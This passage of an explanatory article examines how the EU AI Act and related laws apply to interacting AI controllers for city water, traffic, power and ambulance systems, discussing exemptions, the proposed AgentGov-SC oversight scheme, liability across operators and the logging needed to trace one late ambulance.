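Some water-control software would qualify as high-risk. A sewer controller could fall under waste water, and the European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, includes AI that links water-level data to lock management for road traffic during floods. Software that closed the underpass when the canal rose would resemble that example. But under the draft guidelines, a system counts as road-traffic infrastructure only if its intended user is a road authority or traffic-system operator that a national government has designated as critical. Operators don't have to tell their suppliers about that designation, so a resident might have trouble finding out whether the high-risk duties apply.

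In the scheme's electricity examples, software that forecasts grid imbalances is outside point 2 because it has no direct link to potential harm, even though the European Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect grid stability. Many of the side effects in the canal city are indirect in the same way.

These interpretations could change. The Commission presented the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, took comments until 23 June and has no formal timetable for adopting them, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation.

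The amendment known as the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), has since narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to its introductory text, the provider must intend the component to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software meant solely for automation, efficiency or better performance doesn't qualify. A traffic controller whose developer intended only to shorten queues could therefore be excluded, although changing the lights affects safety. The flood controller has a safety purpose, but its sector isn't on the list.

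The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, also postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports.

### What the Act gives operators and residents

Four articles matter most for the canal city. Article 14 concerns human oversight, and Article 27 an assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights before it goes into use. Article 49 concerns registration. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The Act exempts systems under point 2 from two of the four:

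| Article | Traffic or power system under point 2 | Ambulance dispatch under point 5 | System that isn't high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14: human oversight | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| 27: rights assessment | Exempt | Applies to public bodies and providers of public services | Doesn't apply |
| 49: registration | National register | EU database | Doesn't apply |
| 86: explanation | Exempt | Applies | Doesn't apply |

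If the canal gate's controller is not high-risk, residents have even less protection than under point 2, because the oversight duty does not apply either. The controller could still qualify as high-risk through a separate route for AI built into regulated products, but Article 86 would not apply because it covers only the systems in Annex III.

Article 14 requires, among other things, that the people overseeing a system can disregard its output, override it and stop it in a safe state. That suits a machine that is harmless when it stops. A gate in a rising canal may have no safe state to stop in, so its designers would have to define one in advance, such as opening at a preset level. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human supervisor doesn't by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

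Under the guidelines, linked AI agents count as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A program that collected harm scores from all four controllers and chose a joint plan might therefore bring the whole arrangement under the Act. Four separate controllers that merely affect one another probably wouldn't count as one system, since nobody intended them to work together. If so, a city could take on more legal duties by coordinating its controllers.

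### A fine that no single agency can explain

Butt and colleagues argue that even if every operator in such a city meets its obligations, a resident may have nobody to ask about the combined effect. Their May 2026 preprint predates the Omnibus and treats August 2026 as the likely deadline. They expected the problem to remain even if the deadline was postponed, because it comes from the exemptions in Articles 27 and 86, which don't depend on the timetable.

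They illustrate it with a hypothetical afternoon on a main road in Dubai. The temperature is above 48°C, a metro closure has sent about 15,000 extra commuters onto the road, and a cable fails at a substation. Three controllers respond:

1. The power controller reduces demand by cutting supply to equipment it considers deferrable, including some traffic signals.
2. The traffic controller doesn't know why the signals have degraded. It lengthens the green lights on the main road, and queues spread into residential streets.
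3. The police camera system detects more drivers crossing stop lines and prepares fines.

After 90 minutes, all three controllers still report normal operation. A driver who is fined can challenge the fine, but the police can explain only what the camera recorded and why they issued the fine, not why the power controller cut supply to the signals or why the traffic controller sent cars down that street.

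Other European laws help only partly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can contest some fully automated decisions and ask the organisation responsible for human review. That organisation may have no access to the other two systems' records, which their operators have no duty to supply. The driver may also lose the right to review if someone in the control room nominally supervises the system. The cybersecurity law NIS2 requires operators to manage their own risks, but Butt and colleagues find nothing in it that requires them to assess how their systems interact.

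A driver with a larger loss could sue. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software and let courts order companies to disclose technical documents, but the claimant still has to prove causation across three systems. The Commission proposed a separate directive that would have let courts presume causation in some cases, but withdrew it in February 2025.

The example assumes that Dubai's power controller would treat traffic signals as deferrable, which no public document confirms. The EU Act also generally does not apply in Dubai. The preprint places the police cameras under point 2 in one passage and under law enforcement in another. The second classification is more plausible, and under it the right to an explanation would apply. That right would still cover only the cameras' part in the fine, so the main argument still holds.

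### Three layers of rules

As a remedy, Butt and colleagues propose *AgentGov-SC*, a set of 25 measures in three layers:

- The agent layer covers each controller separately. It sets limits on what the controller may do, detects changes in its behaviour and keeps records.
- The orchestration layer covers interactions. It declares which systems affect each other, forbids certain joint actions and brings operators together when a problem spreads. It contains 12 of the 25 measures.
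- The city layer faces residents. It includes a public register of AI systems and a single route for complaints that involve several agencies.

How much oversight a controller needs depends on what it could do to people, so a simple pump controller might need more than a sophisticated chatbot. In the Dubai scenario, 12 measures from all three layers apply. In a second scenario, where a power controller detects an odd voltage at night and an operator approves its suggestion, only three measures apply, all from the agent layer.

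Nobody has tried the scheme on a working system. Butt and colleagues designed both scenarios to illustrate their own categories and acknowledge that the scenarios show only that the scheme is coherent. They estimate, without measurements, that recognising the Dubai events as one joint problem would take about 30 minutes. That would be too late at the canal, where the decision can take 20 minutes.

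Declaring links in advance would be more useful there. In the Dubai scenario, after about five minutes, this measure stops the power controller from cutting supply to the signals without clearance. However, that is a veto on an action and has the drawbacks described earlier. If a grid needs to shed load within seconds to avoid collapse, waiting for clearance could cause a much larger blackout. A better rule might let the power controller act immediately but require it to notify the traffic controller at the same time.

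### The case for relying on existing law

The Act includes the exemptions because its drafters expected laws for individual sectors to provide equivalent protection for critical infrastructure. Electricity rules, the directive on critical entities and the directive on intelligent transport systems already impose duties on operators. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, they will also require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for systems under point 2.

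There are also practical arguments against requiring explanations, rights assessments and public disclosure. An explanation after a flood doesn't protect a substation, and time spent on rights assessments might be better spent on pumps. Detailed public descriptions of how a city controls its power and water could help an attacker. After major failures, such as those in Texas and at Oroville, investigators have also reconstructed events that crossed several systems.

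Butt and colleagues reply that sector laws protect continuity of service but give residents no right to an explanation. They accept that lighter measures might be enough, such as a duty to notify other operators before taking an action that could endanger their systems, or agreements between pairs of agencies. Only trials could show whether the full scheme is worth its cost.

The existing approach works best for disasters large enough to justify an inquiry. Nobody will appoint a forensic team for one traffic fine or one ambulance that arrived eight minutes late, although many such harms could add up to more than a single flood. Even large cases can take years to resolve. In the Wivenhoe litigation, the appeal court ruled ten years after the flood. A notification duty and shared records would help with both large and small harms, and they cost much less than 25 measures.

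### Guidance for agents from different organisations

Official guidance on AI agents has only begun to address what happens between operators. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, offer a framework that Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. They distinguish three settings by how much control the participants share:

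| Setting | Who can act on a problem | Example in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | South Bend's sewer agents |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share agreed rules, and none controls the whole | The four canal controllers, if their owners have an agreement |
| Open environment | No central authority; control depends on public infrastructure and collective action | Agents that meet over the open internet |

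The city examples are illustrations, not taken from the framework. The table shows that a flood authority that moves from its own network to a shared canal plan can no longer fix every problem itself, because it can't switch off the hospital's agent or change that agent's instructions. Reid and colleagues warn that new failures then arise from misaligned incentives, such as the traffic controller's interest in delay.

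The framework helps an organisation work out which controls it can apply alone and which depend on others. It imposes no requirements and makes no policy recommendations. It covers only agents built on language models, so it doesn't directly address the fixed rules and optimisers that a city is more likely to use for gates and pumps.

Singapore published a framework for agentic AI in January 2026, which Butt and colleagues describe as the first national attempt at guidance specific to agents. They say it addresses organisations that deploy agents, but not cases where several authorities' systems affect one another. A binding rule that applies only in Dubai's international financial district does more to protect the people affected. It requires organisations to provide safeguards in proportion to the risk, including human review and a way to challenge the results of autonomous systems.

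Even a city with strong institutions can have a gap between them. Dubai has a committee of police, power, transport and municipal authorities, and separate arrangements for declared emergencies. The committee meets quarterly, according to Butt and colleagues, so neither would be likely to deal with a problem that develops over 90 minutes when no emergency has been declared.

### Dividing responsibility for one flood

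Courts often begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. This "but for" test can fail when several controllers contribute. Suppose an underpass stays open in up to 20 centimetres of water, and three controllers each send in enough to raise the depth by 12 centimetres, for a total of 36. If any one of them had sent none, the depth would still be 24 centimetres and the road would still be closed, so each operator could truthfully say that its own action made no difference.

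With two such controllers, the depth is 24 centimetres, and removing either one leaves 12. Both therefore meet the test, and a court can hold both responsible. Adding a third makes the flood worse, but none of the three then meets the test, and each can blame the others. Many legal systems have other tests for such cases, though they differ on when to use them.

How to divide the cost among the operators is also open to dispute. If three controllers send water into the underpass that adds 12, 6 and 4 centimetres, the depth is 22 centimetres, and removing any one contribution would keep the road open. Dividing the cost by volume gives shares of about 55, 27 and 18 percent, while dividing it equally, because each contribution was necessary to close the road, gives a third each. Neither method accounts for who could have prevented the flood most cheaply, or whether one operator had warned the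 others.

A software supplier may be at fault if its controller ignored a valid road closure, and an owner may be at fault for connecting the controller without testing it with the others. A duty officer who had two minutes to review a plan shouldn't carry most of the blame just because they made the last human decision. The city can reduce the risk of unfair blame by recording how much time and information the officer had.

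### Tracing one late ambulance

Suppose the canal plan calls for the gate to open at 14:30, once the underpass is closed and ambulances have new routes. An ambulance still arrives eight minutes late. The invented records below come from all four systems.

| Time | Event | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | The power controller cuts off a district to protect equipment, and a communications mast there goes dead | Power company |
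| 14:06 | Ambulance dispatch stops receiving road closures | Hospital |
| 14:10 | The traffic controller closes the underpass and updates its list | Road authority |
| 14:12 | The hospital controller confirms, over another link, that ambulances are using the latest list it has | Hospital, flood authority |
| 14:30 | The flood controller opens the gate | Flood authority |
| 14:36 | An ambulance sets out towards the underpass | Hospital |
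| 14:40 | The crew reaches the barrier and turns back | Hospital |
| 14:57 | The ambulance arrives by the long route | Hospital |

Each controller's log looks normal. An investigator can see the failure only by comparing the time of the closure with the age of the hospital's list. The confirmation at 14:12 was accurate, but the list was at least six minutes old and didn't include the underpass.

The records also show that opening the gate at 14:30 didn't delay the crew. The road was closed because of the plan to open the gate, so the crew would have met a closed barrier at 14:40 even if the gate had stayed shut. Without the road authority's log, an investigator could easily blame the flood controller.

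To make such a trace possible, every controller should record:

- the time, from a clock that all four systems share;
- the measurements and forecasts it used, with the age of each;
- its software version and, for a language-model agent, its instructions and full output;
- every message it sent, received or failed to deliver;
- any human override, with the reason and the time available.

The shared clock matters because if the road authority's and the hospital's clocks could each be wrong by two minutes, nobody could tell whether the confirmation logged at 14:12 came before or after the closure logged at 14:10. The physical equipment should keep separate records, because a controller's log can be wrong, as in the earlier example of the jammed barrier.

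Investigators can then replay the events in a simulator and change one thing at a time. Restoring the mast would put the underpass on the hospital's list and save the eight minutes. A rule that the hospital may not confirm the plan if its list is more than five minutes old would also save that time, provided that staff then radioed the closure to the crews. A replay is less certain for a language-model agent because it may give a different answer to the same input, so the log has to include its original output.

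Cities can test the records before they need them. In an exercise, one team could secretly disconnect a mast and another could try to find the cause from the logs alone. If that takes a week, or if a company refuses to release its data, the city has found a problem without anyone being hurt. AgentGov-SC includes related measures, such as a shared record of messages between systems and a procedure for assigning responsibility across agencies. It would also give regulators and auditors confidential access to details that companies don't want to publish.

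The owners need to agree in advance on log access and storage. The EU Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, which is far too short for a dispute on the scale of Wivenhoe. The owners also need to decide who pays while the investigation continues. The gate's owner could compensate injured people promptly from a common fund, and the four owners could settle their shares later. The patient in the ambulance would then not have to prove which of the four controllers caused the delay before receiving compensation.
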